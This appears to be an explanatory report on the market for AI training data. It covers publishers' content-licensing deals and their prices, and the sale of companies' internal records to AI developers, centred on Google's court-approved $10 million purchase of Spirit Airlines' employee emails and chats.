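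Google licensed Reddit's posts in early 2024 but began a paid AI programme for news publishers only in December 2025. Google reported that 400 publications were taking part in October 2026 (*400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot*, 2026), the month in which CNN and Reach, the owner of the *Daily Mirror*, announced that they had joined. Sicurella's *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content* (2026) reports that the programme is testing article overviews on Google News and customisable audio briefings.

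The table gives the main terms of seven arrangements. Most of the sums come from Quartz and from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

| Seller | Buyer | Year | Reported sum | Duration | Rights granted | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Several, probably including Google | 2024 | $203m | 2 to 3 years | Access to users' posts, including for training | $68m to $102m |
| News Corp | OpenAI | 2024 | Over $250m | 5 years | Current and archived articles, including summaries in ChatGPT's answers | Over $50m |
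| Shutterstock (images) | Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple | 2021–24 | $25m to $50m per deal | Several years | Images, video and their descriptions, for training | Unknown |
| Freepik (images) | Unnamed AI firms | 2024 | About $6m | Unknown | About 200 million images, for training | Unknown |
| Wiley (scholarly) | Unnamed technology company | 2024 | $23m | Unknown | Scholarly content for AI | Unknown |
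| CNN | Google | 2026 | Undisclosed | Several years | "Enhanced" rights for new AI features | Unknown |
| Reach | Google | 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | "Enhanced" rights for new AI features | Unknown |

Reddit's range is wide because its filings gave only the total value of the contracts and the range of their lengths. *Reddit prices IPO shares at $34* (Gould, Or and Roof, 2024) reports that the company expected at least $66.4 million from these contracts in 2024, which suggests an average near the bottom of the range.

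For Reddit and Freepik, the volume of content is also public. Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024) reports over one billion posts and over 16 billion comments by the end of 2023, so Google's reported $60 million a year comes to about a third of a cent per item per year. Freepik's images averaged 3 cents each. Both prices are averages over a whole collection, and a developer that already has 17 billion posts and comments would pay almost nothing for one more.

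Books cost far more per word than Reddit content. Microsoft paid HarperCollins $5,000 a title. If a book has 80,000 words and the average Reddit item has 40, Microsoft paid about 200 times as much per word, even counting Reddit's whole $203 million. A publisher's non-fiction book has been edited, and a developer cannot copy it from a public page. Reddit also has a weaker legal position, because its users own the copyright in their posts and Reddit could not sue a developer for infringement.

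OpenAI paid News Corp partly in credits for using its software, so News Corp received less cash than the headline $50 million a year and now has a reason to build its systems on OpenAI's. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the deal as exclusive, but News Corp later agreed to let Meta use its content for up to $50 million a year (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*), so any exclusivity must have been narrow or short.

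Google's deals with CNN and Reach are even harder to assess, and other publishers cannot use either one to work out what to charge. CNN and Google did not say which products would use CNN's journalism. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content*, found no price, contract length or payment formula in the Reach announcement, and no mention of whether the deal covers Gemini, Google's chatbot.

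### What a licence is worth to the seller

Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, keeps a list of AI content deals, which had 99 entries by September 2026. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he argues that the $50 million a year that News Corp receives in licensing fees is small next to its revenue but could exceed the profit of most of its publications. The articles already exist, so nearly all of the fee is profit.

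This holds only if the licence does not reduce the publisher's readership. A reader who gets a summary from a chatbot may never visit the site, and Sicurella writes that media companies have reported losing between 20% and nearly half of their web traffic to AI search. If a publisher earns $10 million a year from its website and loses 20% of its visitors, a $1 million licence makes up half the loss. But the publisher might have lost those readers anyway, since a developer without a licence could summarise other outlets. In that case the $1 million is a gain.

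Reddit earns far less from data licences than from advertising. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million (EconoTimes, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*, 2026), of which advertising brought in $847 million (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026). The other $48 million, or about 5%, came from all other sources, including data licences.

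Search engines were sending Reddit fewer visitors, and the company warned that its daily audience could shrink by a low double-digit percentage in the next quarter. If advertising revenue fell by 10% as a result, Reddit would lose about $85 million a quarter, more than it could be earning from licences.

That helps to explain what Reddit wants from its next contracts. The ones it signed in January 2024 expire between January 2026 and January 2027. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that, in addition to payment, Reddit's executives want chatbots to cite Reddit and send users to the site. Reddit has also discussed a price that rises as its posts become more useful to AI answers, according to Quartz. Investors had evidently hoped licences would bring in much more than 5% of revenue, because Reddit's shares fell 21% on 31 July 2026, after it announced no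 new ones.

### Few buyers and many sellers

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mapped 78 deals and call the market "relatively concentrated", but also describe "persistent market fragmentation". Both descriptions can be right. A few developers buy much of the content, but each seller negotiates its own terms, so there is no common price.

Other lists show the same imbalance. *Feeding the machines* (Gebert, 2025) found 52 deals outside China up to May 2025, involving 38 sellers and only 12 developers. Perplexity, an AI search company, had signed 37% of the deals and OpenAI 29%. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), from Kelly's newsletter Media and the Machine, listed 91 deals as of June 2026. OpenAI had signed the most, with 24, almost double the number for Microsoft or Meta. The most frequent seller, Shutterstock, had signed seven.

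News publishers signed 48 of those 91 deals, compared with 16 for music and audio and 12 for images and video. Gebert suggests that developers like news because editors have checked it and because publishers usually own the copyright, so one signature is enough. Licensing an academic article may involve an author, a university and a publisher.

Kelly thinks smaller sellers benefit because no publisher dominates the market, but a seller's bargaining power depends on how many buyers compete for its content. If two developers want a magazine's archive and one drops out, the other can offer little more than the magazine's cost of supplying it. Developers would bid more for exclusive licences, but few sellers offer them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe 24 large deals in detail and mark four as exclusive. Two of these are company investments or takeovers and one is the Anthropic settlement,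 which leaves only News Corp's licence.

These shares are based on the number of deals that were announced or leaked, not on their value. Kelly's list includes no announced licence for Anthropic, but Marty Pesis of the data supplier Troveo told Kelly he thinks the company has paid for content privately. OpenAI may therefore lead partly because it is more willing to publicise its purchases, which Kelly thinks it does to reassure publishers.

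### The shift from training to live access

Kelly counted two deals in 2023 that gave an AI product live access to content or required it to credit the source. He counted 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. Across all deals, he counted 12 in 2023 and 28 in 2024, and projected 36 for 2026. Deals with live access or credit therefore rose from about a sixth of the total in 2023 to well over a third in 2024, and would reach about nine tenths in 2026 if his projections hold.

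Kelly says that training was part of the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 and is now the main emphasis in roughly 40% to 50%. A contract can cover both uses, so the two shares add up to more than 100%.

Gebert's list suggests that live access was common earlier. Of her 52 deals, 42 dated from 2024. Forty covered live retrieval and 16 covered training, including four that covered both. The difference from Kelly probably comes from Perplexity, which accounts for about 19 of Gebert's deals. Perplexity runs a search product and signed many news publishers through a single programme, which Kelly may have counted differently. Both lists suggest that live access plays a large role, but the size of the shift depends on what counts as one deal.

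### Why fresh content holds its price better than archives

Suppose a publisher has an archive of one million articles and adds 50,000 a year. A developer pays 10 cents an article to train on them, or $100,000 for the archive. Each year after that, it needs only the new articles, which cost $5,000, so the publisher earns $120,000 over five years.

Suppose instead that the developer's chatbot uses the publisher's articles to answer five million questions a year and the developer pays one cent each time. The publisher earns $50,000 a year, or $250,000 over five years, and more if people use the chatbot more. These prices are invented, but a publisher that sells its archive for training is paid only once, unless the contract makes the developer pay again for each new model it trains.

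Competition between sellers also affects archives more than current news. A developer already has much of an old article's content from other articles, but no archive contains this morning's election result. A publisher can also withhold future news from a developer that breaks the contract.

Like the Wikimedia Foundation, Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, thinks that live access might infringe copyright even if training does not. A developer therefore has a reason to license live access even if it expects to win its lawsuits over training.

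Live access earns the most for material that others cannot quickly reproduce, such as an investigation, a local council report or thousands of recent reviews of a plumber. Fresh news may not be worth much when many outlets carry it. If thirty outlets report the same election result, a developer needs only one of them and can choose the cheapest.

Demand for training data may last longer than these figures suggest. Kelly rejects the claim that models have run out of material, because people record more of the world every year on phones and cameras. Troveo told him that an AI company had paid for a database of dog barks. A unique archive of sounds or images may sell better than an archive of news stories that many outlets covered.

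### Marketplaces, shared revenue and collective licences

Negotiating a contract is slow and expensive, so several companies now offer publishers a standard way to sell their content. Reuters put its archive on Snowflake's marketplace in August 2026. The archive contains journalism in five languages going back to 1987 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Reuters opens 39 years of news archives to AI buyers on Snowflake*). The buyers are businesses that want news in their own AI tools, for example to follow a company or industry over many years.

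Snowflake's customers can use the data where it is stored instead of copying it, which reduces the risk of a leak. Reuters has not disclosed its prices or whether buyers may train models on its archive. By the time Reuters joined, 17 publishers were selling through a Snowflake service for AI applications. Snowflake says some had signed six-figure deals, priced either at a flat fee or by use. A publisher would need 250 deals of $200,000 a year to match what News Corp gets from OpenAI.

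Microsoft closed its general Azure DataMarket in 2017 and opened a narrower one, the Publisher Content Marketplace, in 2026. The new marketplace lets publishers set terms for AI training and pays them according to use. Publishers' articles are more alike than the datasets on a general marketplace, and buyers can tell a good deal about quality from the publisher's name. Marketplaces for published content may therefore avoid some of the problems that kept general ones small, though there is little evidence yet of how much they pay publishers.

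Digiday reports that any marketplace will struggle if every deal has its own terms, and that shared standards for permissions, prices and reports of use would help. Even with a standard, the buyer still has to agree to pay. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that early prices and intermediaries' commissions will be hard to change once the industry gets used to them. If a marketplace takes 30% of each payment while publishers have few alternatives, later publishers may have to accept the same cut.

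Some developers offer a share of revenue instead. ProRata, an AI search start-up, promises publishers half of the revenue from its Gist.AI product, though half the revenue of a small product may be worth less than a tiny fee from a much larger one. Kelly said in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, ProRata's publishers had not yet received anything.

Other sellers hope to earn money from customers that AI answers send them. Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, has a deal with OpenAI that puts a request-a-quote button in the chatbot's answers, so a question about plumbers can produce a lead for Yelp. Kelly expects newspapers to sell subscriptions in the same way. The arrangement suits companies that sell something beyond the text, but is little help to a site that depends on advertising.

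The Copyright Clearance Center, which has long sold photocopying licences, offers a blanket licence for AI on behalf of copyright owners, although Sag doubts that all of them have authorised it. Publishers are also organising without selling a joint licence. InternetUA's *CNN і Google уклали угоду щодо ШІ в журналістиці* (2026) reports that SPUR, a coalition against unauthorised use of news content, gained *The New York Times*, the AFP news agency and *The Economist* in October 2026 and has more than 80 members in over 20 countries. A large enough group could make it harder for a developer to replace one outlet's coverage with another's, though competition law limits how far publishers can set prices together.

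### Who is left out

A local newspaper with 200,000 articles would earn about $700 a year if each article sold for the average price of a Reddit post, or a single payment of $6,000 at the price of a Freepik image. Neither amount would justify a contract if each side had to spend $10,000 on lawyers. A marketplace with standard terms might cut that cost to $100 and give small publishers access to buyers, but they could still earn very little, because their articles would be worth no more to the buyer.

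The newspaper also has little bargaining power, because a large model would answer almost as well without its 200,000 articles. Its best material is probably local news that nobody else reports, but few people ask a chatbot about one town, so payment by use would not bring in much either. If users asked 20,000 such questions a year and the developer paid one cent for each, the newspaper would earn $200 a year.

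Kelly describes mid-sized publishers as being in a particularly difficult position. Large publishers have lawyers to negotiate or sue, and small ones mostly want readers to find them. Mid-sized publishers depend too much on their own sites to welcome free summaries, but lack the staff to pursue a deal. More than 30 American local newspaper companies, with 400 titles between them, have jointly sued OpenAI and Microsoft, which spreads the legal cost.

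Publishers outside the richest markets earn less from licensing, and those in less common languages may earn nothing. Tobitt reports that OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year, roughly a tenth or less of News Corp's. Gebert found only five languages in the deals up to May 2025: English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish. The gap has narrowed somewhat since then, as Google's programme has added regional publishers in many places and OpenAI has signed the Brazilian newspaper *Folha*.

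People who write online are in the weakest position because they usually have no contract with the developer. Vana, a start-up that pools personal data from more than a million users, told reporters that typical payouts were a few dollars.

### Whether licensing could supply a whole model

Sag argues that licences could never replace the open web as the source of training data for the largest language models. His argument matters to the fair use cases because content owners cite existing deals as evidence that developers could have paid.

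Many of these deals, he says, do not show that. Reddit sells reliable access to its posts, since it does not own the copyright in them. Axel Springer and News Corp sell access to articles behind a paywall and the right to summarise them. A developer might want these things even if training were clearly lawful.

Where a deal does cover copyright permission for training, Sag doubts that it could be repeated often enough:

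1. The leading models need trillions of tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a model divides text.
2. A single work adds almost nothing to such a model, so negotiating for it costs more than it is worth.
3. Only owners of large collections are worth negotiating with, and there are few of them.
4. Those collections are too small and too alike. *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3.

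The last figure implies that the newspaper publishes about 47 million tokens a year. User-written sites come much closer to the amount of text needed to train a large language model. If Reddit's 17 billion items average 40 words, they contain about 900 billion tokens, equal to 6% of the amount used to train Llama 3. But few sites are that large, and Sag notes that big technology companies already own some of them.

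Sag also considers a collecting society like ASCAP, which licenses songs on behalf of their writers. ASCAP can pay according to which songs people play, and it skips payments that are too small to send. Nobody can reliably tell which texts shaped a model's answer, so Sag thinks an AI equivalent would have to divide its money equally, and most shares would be too small to be worth sending.

Supporters of licensing reply that Sag's argument concerns the whole internet, while most of the owners asking for payment are professional publishers. A court could require licences for books, journals and newspapers without requiring them for forum comments. Each publisher holds the rights to many works, so the number of contracts would be manageable, and the largest developers could afford them. At HarperCollins's price, licensing the 480,000 works in the Anthropic settlement would cost $2.4 billion.

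The reply is persuasive about the largest developers, but $2.4 billion would price most of their smaller competitors out of the market. Publishers also do not always hold the rights they would need to sell, as Meta found when it tried to license books. A rule that separates professional work from other writing would have to deal with bloggers, self-published authors and specialist forums, whose writing may be as good as a magazine's.

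Sag's objection to collective licences is much weaker for live access, where he sees a case for licences. A chatbot can record each page it fetches, and the developer can pay the owner for that use, much as ASCAP pays for a performance. His argument limits what licences for training can replace, but it leaves room for a market in current content and in professional collections that developers want for their quality. He accepts that the *Times* may be worth paying for as a useful extra in the training data.

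### Why estimates of the market's size disagree

Quartz cites two market research firms for 2025. Fortune Business Insights valued the whole market for AI training datasets at $3.59 billion, while MarketIntelo valued dataset licensing alone at $4.8 billion. Licensing is only part of that market, so at least one figure is wrong or the firms define "dataset" differently. In the column *On Neutral Ground*, the consultant Kohl writes that AI companies committed an estimated $2.9 billion in 2025 to a fairly small number of large publishers.

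Much of the difference may come from whether researchers count the full commitment when a deal is signed or the payments made each year. News Corp's licence counts as $250 million in the year it was signed by the first method and $50 million a year by the second. If Kohl's $2.9 billion covers contracts that last three years on average, the payments come to just under $1 billion a year.

Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the market. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 deals, including $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, about $8 billion for the software company Informatica, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Adding up the values in the list would give a market worth more than $20 billion, almost all of it from transactions that licensed no content. Researchers also disagree about whether to count payments to specialists who write new training data.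 Mercor, which finds such specialists, had annualised revenue of $450 million, nine times the annual value of News Corp's deal with OpenAI.

Even the number of deals is uncertain. Kelly had found 91 by June 2026, while Jurcys and Fenwick cite a count of about 280 two months earlier. Google's programme has 400 publications, which could mean 400 deals or far fewer, since one publisher may own dozens of titles. JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. Applied to Kelly's 91, that would mean 4,550 to 9,100 private deals, but this is one person's guess, and the value of those deals is unknown.

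Disclosed deals show that large developers pay eight-figure sums each year to a few sellers, and that sellers can license the same content to several developers. These deals are a poor guide to the typical price, because companies and reporters have more reason to publicise large deals than small ones, and publishers that asked for money and got nothing seldom announce it. Most contracts also combine archive access, current articles, permission to train and sometimes software credits, so outsiders can't tell how much the developer paid for each.

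Lists compiled from press reports also contain mistakes. Gebert's ranking of the largest deals attributes the whole $203 million that Reddit reported from several contracts to Google, and omits News Corp's larger deal.

The accounts of listed companies are the firmest evidence, because investors can sue over false ones. Shutterstock's chief executive said it expected $138 million from AI licensing in 2024, up from $104 million in 2023. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024. Gebert describes $65 million of that as non-recurring, so a forecast that assumed the same income in later years would include money the company did not expect to receive again.

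## Sales of companies' internal records

Besides licensing writing from publishers, AI developers have since about 2025 paid for companies' internal records, which are the emails, chats, documents, tickets and code history that staff write for one another. Developers cannot copy these records from the web, so they need a company willing to sell them. Most of the known sellers so far have been companies that were closing down.

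### Why developers want records of ordinary work

Many developers now build agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using ordinary software. Agents increasingly handle customer service, invoice checks and clinical trial management, according to Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026). The article summarizes an investigation by the technology publication The Information, which interviewed about 20 people in the trade.

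朱 (2026), in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了*, argues that AI agents need working knowledge of how jobs are done, and that the public internet holds little of it. Textbooks explain what an invoice is, for example, but seldom describe what a clerk does when the total is wrong, whom she asks, or how long she waits before asking again.

Developers train agents partly in simulated workplaces, which the industry calls reinforcement learning gyms, according to Gizmodo. A gym works roughly like this:

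1. Engineers build copies of office software, such as email, chat and a ticket system, and fill them with messages and files.
2. They give the agent a task, such as finding out why the company paid a supplier twice.
3. The agent searches, reads and writes until it finishes or gives up.
4. A program scores the result, for instance by checking whether the agent found the duplicate invoice.
5. Training adjusts the model's numbers so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely, and the agent tries again.

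Internal records supply the contents of the simulated office and many of the tasks. Engineers could invent an inbox of 50 tidy messages, but an agent would find a duplicate invoice in it far too easily. A real inbox has thousands of messages, some of them out of date or wrong. Ali Ansari, who founded the data firm micro1, calls this "the messiness of the real world" in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (Shao, 2026). Ansari sells such data, but his point is reasonable.

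### One fault in four records

朱 gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. The fault leaves traces in several systems, and with some invented details they might look like this:

| Record | Contents | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket, 9:10 | Zoë in accounts cannot log in to the staff website | The problem as a non-expert describes it |
| Chat, 9:25 to 10:40 | Two engineers blame the network, rule it out, then notice that everyone locked out has an accent in their name | The reasoning, including a wrong turn |
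| Code change, 11:15 | Four altered lines let the login page accept accented letters, and a new test checks that it does | The repair and a way to check it |
| Email, 11:30 | An engineer asks staff to try again and explains what to do if they are still locked out | How the repair reached the users |

To turn this into an exercise, a developer would restore the code as it stood at 9:10, give the agent Zoë's ticket and check whether the agent's repair passes the engineers' test. Nobody has to write a model answer. The agent may also find a quicker way to repair the code than the engineers did, which it could not learn by imitating their messages.

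A company's tickets, chats, emails and code changes are useful together only if something connects them, such as a ticket number that the engineers quoted in the chat and in the code change. Without such a link, the buyer can't tell which records belong to the same piece of work. Programmers publish many code changes on the open web, but usually without the related chats and emails.

### Brokers and prices

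Some companies sell their records through firms that help start-ups close. SimpleClosure, the best known, handles taxes, payroll and paperwork, and in April 2026 it added Asset Hub, a service that sells a client's code and workplace records. A *Forbes* report, excerpted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, describes cielo24, a transcription company that sold 13 years of chats, tickets and emails when it shut. Sunset, a competitor of SimpleClosure, also has a fast-growing data resale business.

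Other firms buy records on behalf of AI developers or to build gyms themselves. Mercor, micro1 and Turing started by recruiting skilled people and now also supply training data. Protege works more like a traditional broker, organising other companies' data and selling access to it.

| Buyer or broker | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleClosure | Usually $10,000 to $100,000 per dataset | The company, to *Forbes* |
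| SimpleClosure, for one crypto start-up | About $25,000 for code, and probably $15,000 for workplace records | *MIT Technology Review* |
| Turing | Tens of thousands of dollars per codebase, on average | Its chief executive, to The Information |
| Mercor, for the start-up Warmly | Up to $300,000, which Warmly refused | The Information |
| Unnamed brokers | $350,000 to $1.8 million | Pitches reviewed by *WIRED* |
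| Google, for Spirit Airlines | $10 million | Court filing |

The prices at the top of the table are for small companies that have closed, and several of the higher ones are offers. According to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026), the *WIRED* figures come from emails in which brokers tried to persuade companies to sell. One broker raised the possibility of $2 million, and the pitches put AI developers' spending on private data at more than $45 billion. Brokers have reason to quote high numbers before they have seen the files, so these figures are weak evidence of what sellers receive.

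SimpleClosure's own numbers suggest much smaller sums. heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, which also relies on *Forbes*, reports that the company had received just over $1 million for almost 100 datasets, an average of little more than $10,000 each. That is the bottom of the range the company called typical. The difference may be because the range describes what buyers pay, while the million is what reached the founders, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*.

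By October 2026 Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals, and SimpleClosure expected to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). If 200 deals produced that total, the average would be $50,000, about five times the earlier average. Either prices have risen steeply, a few large sales make up most of the money, or the forecast is optimistic.

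Protege told The Information that its transactions had grown from $30 million to at least $100 million in a year. Not all of this is for emails and chats; The Information had earlier described Protege's suppliers as organisations such as medical laboratories, production studios and a Polish football league. micro1 said in a court filing that it had completed more than 50 data deals in 45 days, but named no sellers, customers or prices. Shao concludes that there is no reliable market average for a failed company's data.

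### The auction of Spirit Airlines' records

The largest sale on record, and the one with the most public detail, involved Spirit, an American budget airline. Spirit filed for bankruptcy in August 2025 and stopped flying on 2 May 2026. About 17,000 people lost their jobs. Its advisers then sold its remaining assets, including its data.

PPC Land lists what was in the lot, from the asset schedule that Spirit filed with the court:

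- 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, going back to 2018
- 500 million records from Microsoft Teams, the company's chat service
- 667,563 IT tickets
- about 30 million lines of code, with 372,585 recorded changes and the reviewers' comments
- 175,658 employee records, the oldest from 1986, together with payroll, tax forms and time cards
- fares, fuel, maintenance and crew records

Spirit's internal tickets, chats, emails and code changes covered many years, so a buyer could trace thousands of faults through them. Spirit withheld its 97.5 million customer profiles, nearly 16 million customer chats and 31 million call recordings. This protected passengers' privacy but also removed the records most useful for training customer service agents.

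On Friday 14 August Google won the auction with a bid of $10 million, and Mercor became the backup buyer at $7.5 million. Airways, an aviation magazine, reports that according to a declaration by Spirit's banker, Mercor had also offered $10 million on condition that it could de-identify the records with its own tools. Spirit preferred Google's offer, under which a third party would do that work at Google's expense. The $2.5 million gap between Mercor's two offers roughly measures how much it valued control over de-identification, either because its own tools were cheaper or because it expected them to preserve more useful detail.

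Spirit's deal with Google is a sale, not a data licence. Spirit may keep copies of the records only to wind up its business or comply with the law, and may not sell them to anyone else. Google takes the records "as is", and Spirit's promise that it owns them expires when the sale closes, so Google would have little recourse if a customer or supplier later objected.

Spirit's lawyers filed the result of the sale at 10 p.m. on a Friday, and objections were due by 4 p.m. the following Monday. The flight attendants' union objected, and the court paused the sale on 19 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's attempt to buy Spirit Airlines' data might come unstuck* (2026). The next day micro1 made a late offer, which it valued at $12.5 million. It promised to leave out sensitive employment material, destroy the raw employment records after processing them and let an independent reviewer check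 a 1% sample. It planned to pass the records on to AI developers. If it had five customers, it would have needed $2.5 million from each to cover its bid, before the cost of cleaning the records.

Google kept the deal because the auction had closed, according to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026). Creditors lost a possible $2.5 million, but if late offers could win, bidders would have less reason to make their best offer during the auction.

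### What the critics objected to

The original contract required a contractor to remove anything that could identify a "consumer", but did not mention employees. Lucy Thomson, the court-appointed privacy ombudsman, reviewed the risk to Spirit's 97 million customers but not the risk to staff, who had written most of the messages. She recommended approval in October.

Abigail Kunkler and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji are lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that filed a brief supporting the union. Their article, *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), points out that the messages might show who had tried to organise a union or who was ill. They also argue that Google's promise not to identify anyone would do little to protect employees, because normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. They add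 that if the court approved the sale, employers would have a reason to collect as much data as possible about their staff in case they could one day sell it.

De-identification was difficult because the contract required the contractor to remove personal details "while preserving referential integrity across the data set", which means keeping the connections between records. The contractor might replace each engineer's name with a code, so that Person 4127 is the same person in the ticket, the chat and the code change. These connections make the archive valuable for training, since they let a developer follow the repair from start to finish. But everything else Person 4127 wrote over eight years would carry the same code, so one message mentioning that he was the only night mechanic at a small airport would identify him in all of it.

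Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer quoted by PPC Land, noted that Google had been arguing in two competition cases that it could hardly anonymise search data well enough to share with rivals. Search data and airline emails pose different anonymisation problems, so both positions can be right, but Google had an interest in each.

On 8 October, 121 members of Congress (Smalley, 2026) sent Google and Spirit a letter with six demands (Office of Rep. Hoyle, 2026). The last concerns safety reports, a subject raised by the pilots' union. Airlines depend on pilots and crew to report their own mistakes and fatigue voluntarily, and staff may stop doing so if they think an outsider will read the reports.

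### The revised terms and the court's approval

Google and the unions spent October and early November negotiating, and the court postponed its hearing five times. On 9 November Spirit filed a revised agreement. Its main terms can be set against the lawmakers' demands:

| What the lawmakers wanted | What the revised terms provide |
|---|---|
| Leave out employee information as far as possible, including emails about flight attendants | Health data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents stay out. Emails and chats stay in, after de-identification |
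| Agree the de-identification method with the workers | A stricter method, and an independent reviewer chosen in consultation with the unions |
| Ban the profiling of groups of workers | Google may not knowingly identify people or profile employees |
| Leave out voluntary safety reports | Safety records stay out, as does material that the union contract makes confidential |
| Limit later use and transfer | Google must treat the data as confidential and process it in a secure environment |

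The right-hand column is based on Shepardson's *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (2026), Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026). According to Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*, the reviewer must examine the contractor's assessment of the risk of identification before the contractor can certify the data. This addresses one of EPIC's complaints, that employees' representatives originally had no part in the process.

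Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. He found that the procedures for de-identifying the data complied with the law. The flight attendants' union had agreed to withdraw its objection if the written order matched the terms it had negotiated. As of 18 November, the court had not entered that order, and nobody had confirmed that Google had the data.

If the safeguards are part of the court's order, the union could probably complain to the judge about a violation, but it would have to discover the violation first. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji thought employees would have less recourse under the original contract. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that the risk remains because each copy, licence or breach of such a dataset gives someone a new chance to connect the details.

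Spirit's workers had a union to bargain for them, but the founder of a ten-person start-up can sell the company's chats through a broker without a hearing, an ombudsman or notice to the people who wrote them. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*, warns that employees may never learn of the risks.

### What Google paid for each message

Google's $10 million price averages about 1.7 cents for each of the 600 million emails and Teams records, or 1.6 cents if the 38 million stored files in the schedule are included. Both averages leave out the value of the code, the tickets and the fare data. If Google valued those at half the price, it paid about 0.8 cents a message.

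Cleaning the data raises the average cost of a message. If the contractor removes a fifth of the messages, 480 million remain, and the average rises to 2.1 cents. Google also pays for the cleaning, and every $1 million it spends adds about 0.2 cents to the average.

Google's licence with Reddit costs about a third of a cent per post or comment each year, so over five years it would cost about the same per item as Spirit's messages. Reddit can also charge other developers for the same posts, while Spirit can sell its messages only once. However, Reddit's posts are already public, and most of Spirit's messages are probably routine.

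Some people thought the price was low. PPC Land describes a discussion on X in which one commenter guessed that the archive was worth three to five times as much, because a data firm could sell it to several developers. micro1's offer of $12.5 million gives that guess some support, though it was only a quarter higher than Google's.

Spirit's staff get none of the money from the sale. Novaknown reports that lenders who financed the bankruptcy are paid first, and Spirit's plan also makes payments to its top three executives depend on how much asset sales raise. The usual argument against paying data subjects, that each share would be tiny, is weaker here than for most datasets. $10 million split equally among the 17,000 people who lost their jobs would be almost $590 each.

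### Why failing companies sold first

A company that is closing has no customers or market share left to protect, and the founder or liquidator who decides whether to sell gets the credit for any money raised. Brokers do much of the work of preparing the records. The crypto founder expected about $40,000 from code and workplace records, which would not interest a large company but matters to someone paying a failed company's last bills. The company's promises to its customers still apply, but fewer people are left to enforce them.

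A company that is still trading must also weigh the business it could lose. Suppose a broker offers an engineering firm a one-time fee for its emails and tickets. The firm estimates a 10% chance that news of the sale will drive away a customer who would have brought in $400,000 a year for five years, an expected loss of $200,000. Lawyers and engineers would cost another $150,000. The firm should refuse $40,000, and at $350,000, the lowest fee in the pitches that *WIRED* saw, it would only break even. It should accept $1 million unless it has other concerns, such as staff writing less frankly once they know outsiders might read their messages.

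The start-up Warmly was not failing when it agreed in late June 2026 to join HubSpot, a software company. Eight days later, Mercor asked to buy or license Warmly's chats, code history, files and meeting transcripts. Warmly's chief executive received four such offers in all and refused them all, according to Financial News. HubSpot said that it had acquired Warmly's people and that the deal included no data.

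Large companies also have reason to refuse because the buyer may use their records to automate what they sell. Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, said in the interview *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* that AI developers' customers will not hand over data that could automate much of their business, so developers hire those customers' former employees. Refusing therefore gives a company only partial protection, since a bank that guards its files cannot stop its former analysts from describing how they worked.

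Some operating companies appear to sell their internal records, though few have said so publicly. *WIRED* reviewed pitches that brokers sent to companies they hoped would sell their files, and the title of *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data* gives a price for data from firms that install heating and air conditioning. Protege's suppliers are also operating organisations, but the laboratory results and football footage they supply are very different from staff emails. No large operating company appears to have announced a licence for its employees' messages.

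### Whether the records make better agents

Developers could fill a gym without buying anyone's emails. They could have a model invent a company and write its correspondence, which costs little, exposes no one's private information and allows tasks with known answers. They could also pay experts to write realistic tasks. Foody said Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, with some experts earning up to $200 an hour. At that rate, Mercor spends as much on contractors in a week as Google bid for the whole Spirit archive, so developers still seem to rely far more on commissioned work than on old records.

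No company has released a test that compares training on real records with the alternatives, according to *MIT Technology Review*. A useful test would train two copies of the same model on equal budgets, one in a gym built from real records and the other in a gym built from invented or commissioned material, and compare them on office tasks from companies that appear in neither. Developers may have done this privately. If real records proved better, they would have a reason not to publish the result, because it would raise the price of records they buy later.

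The bids for Spirit show that three firms expected its records to be worth millions of dollars. Nobody had trained a model on the records yet, so the bids are not evidence that they improve one, and Google can easily afford to spend $10 million on an experiment.

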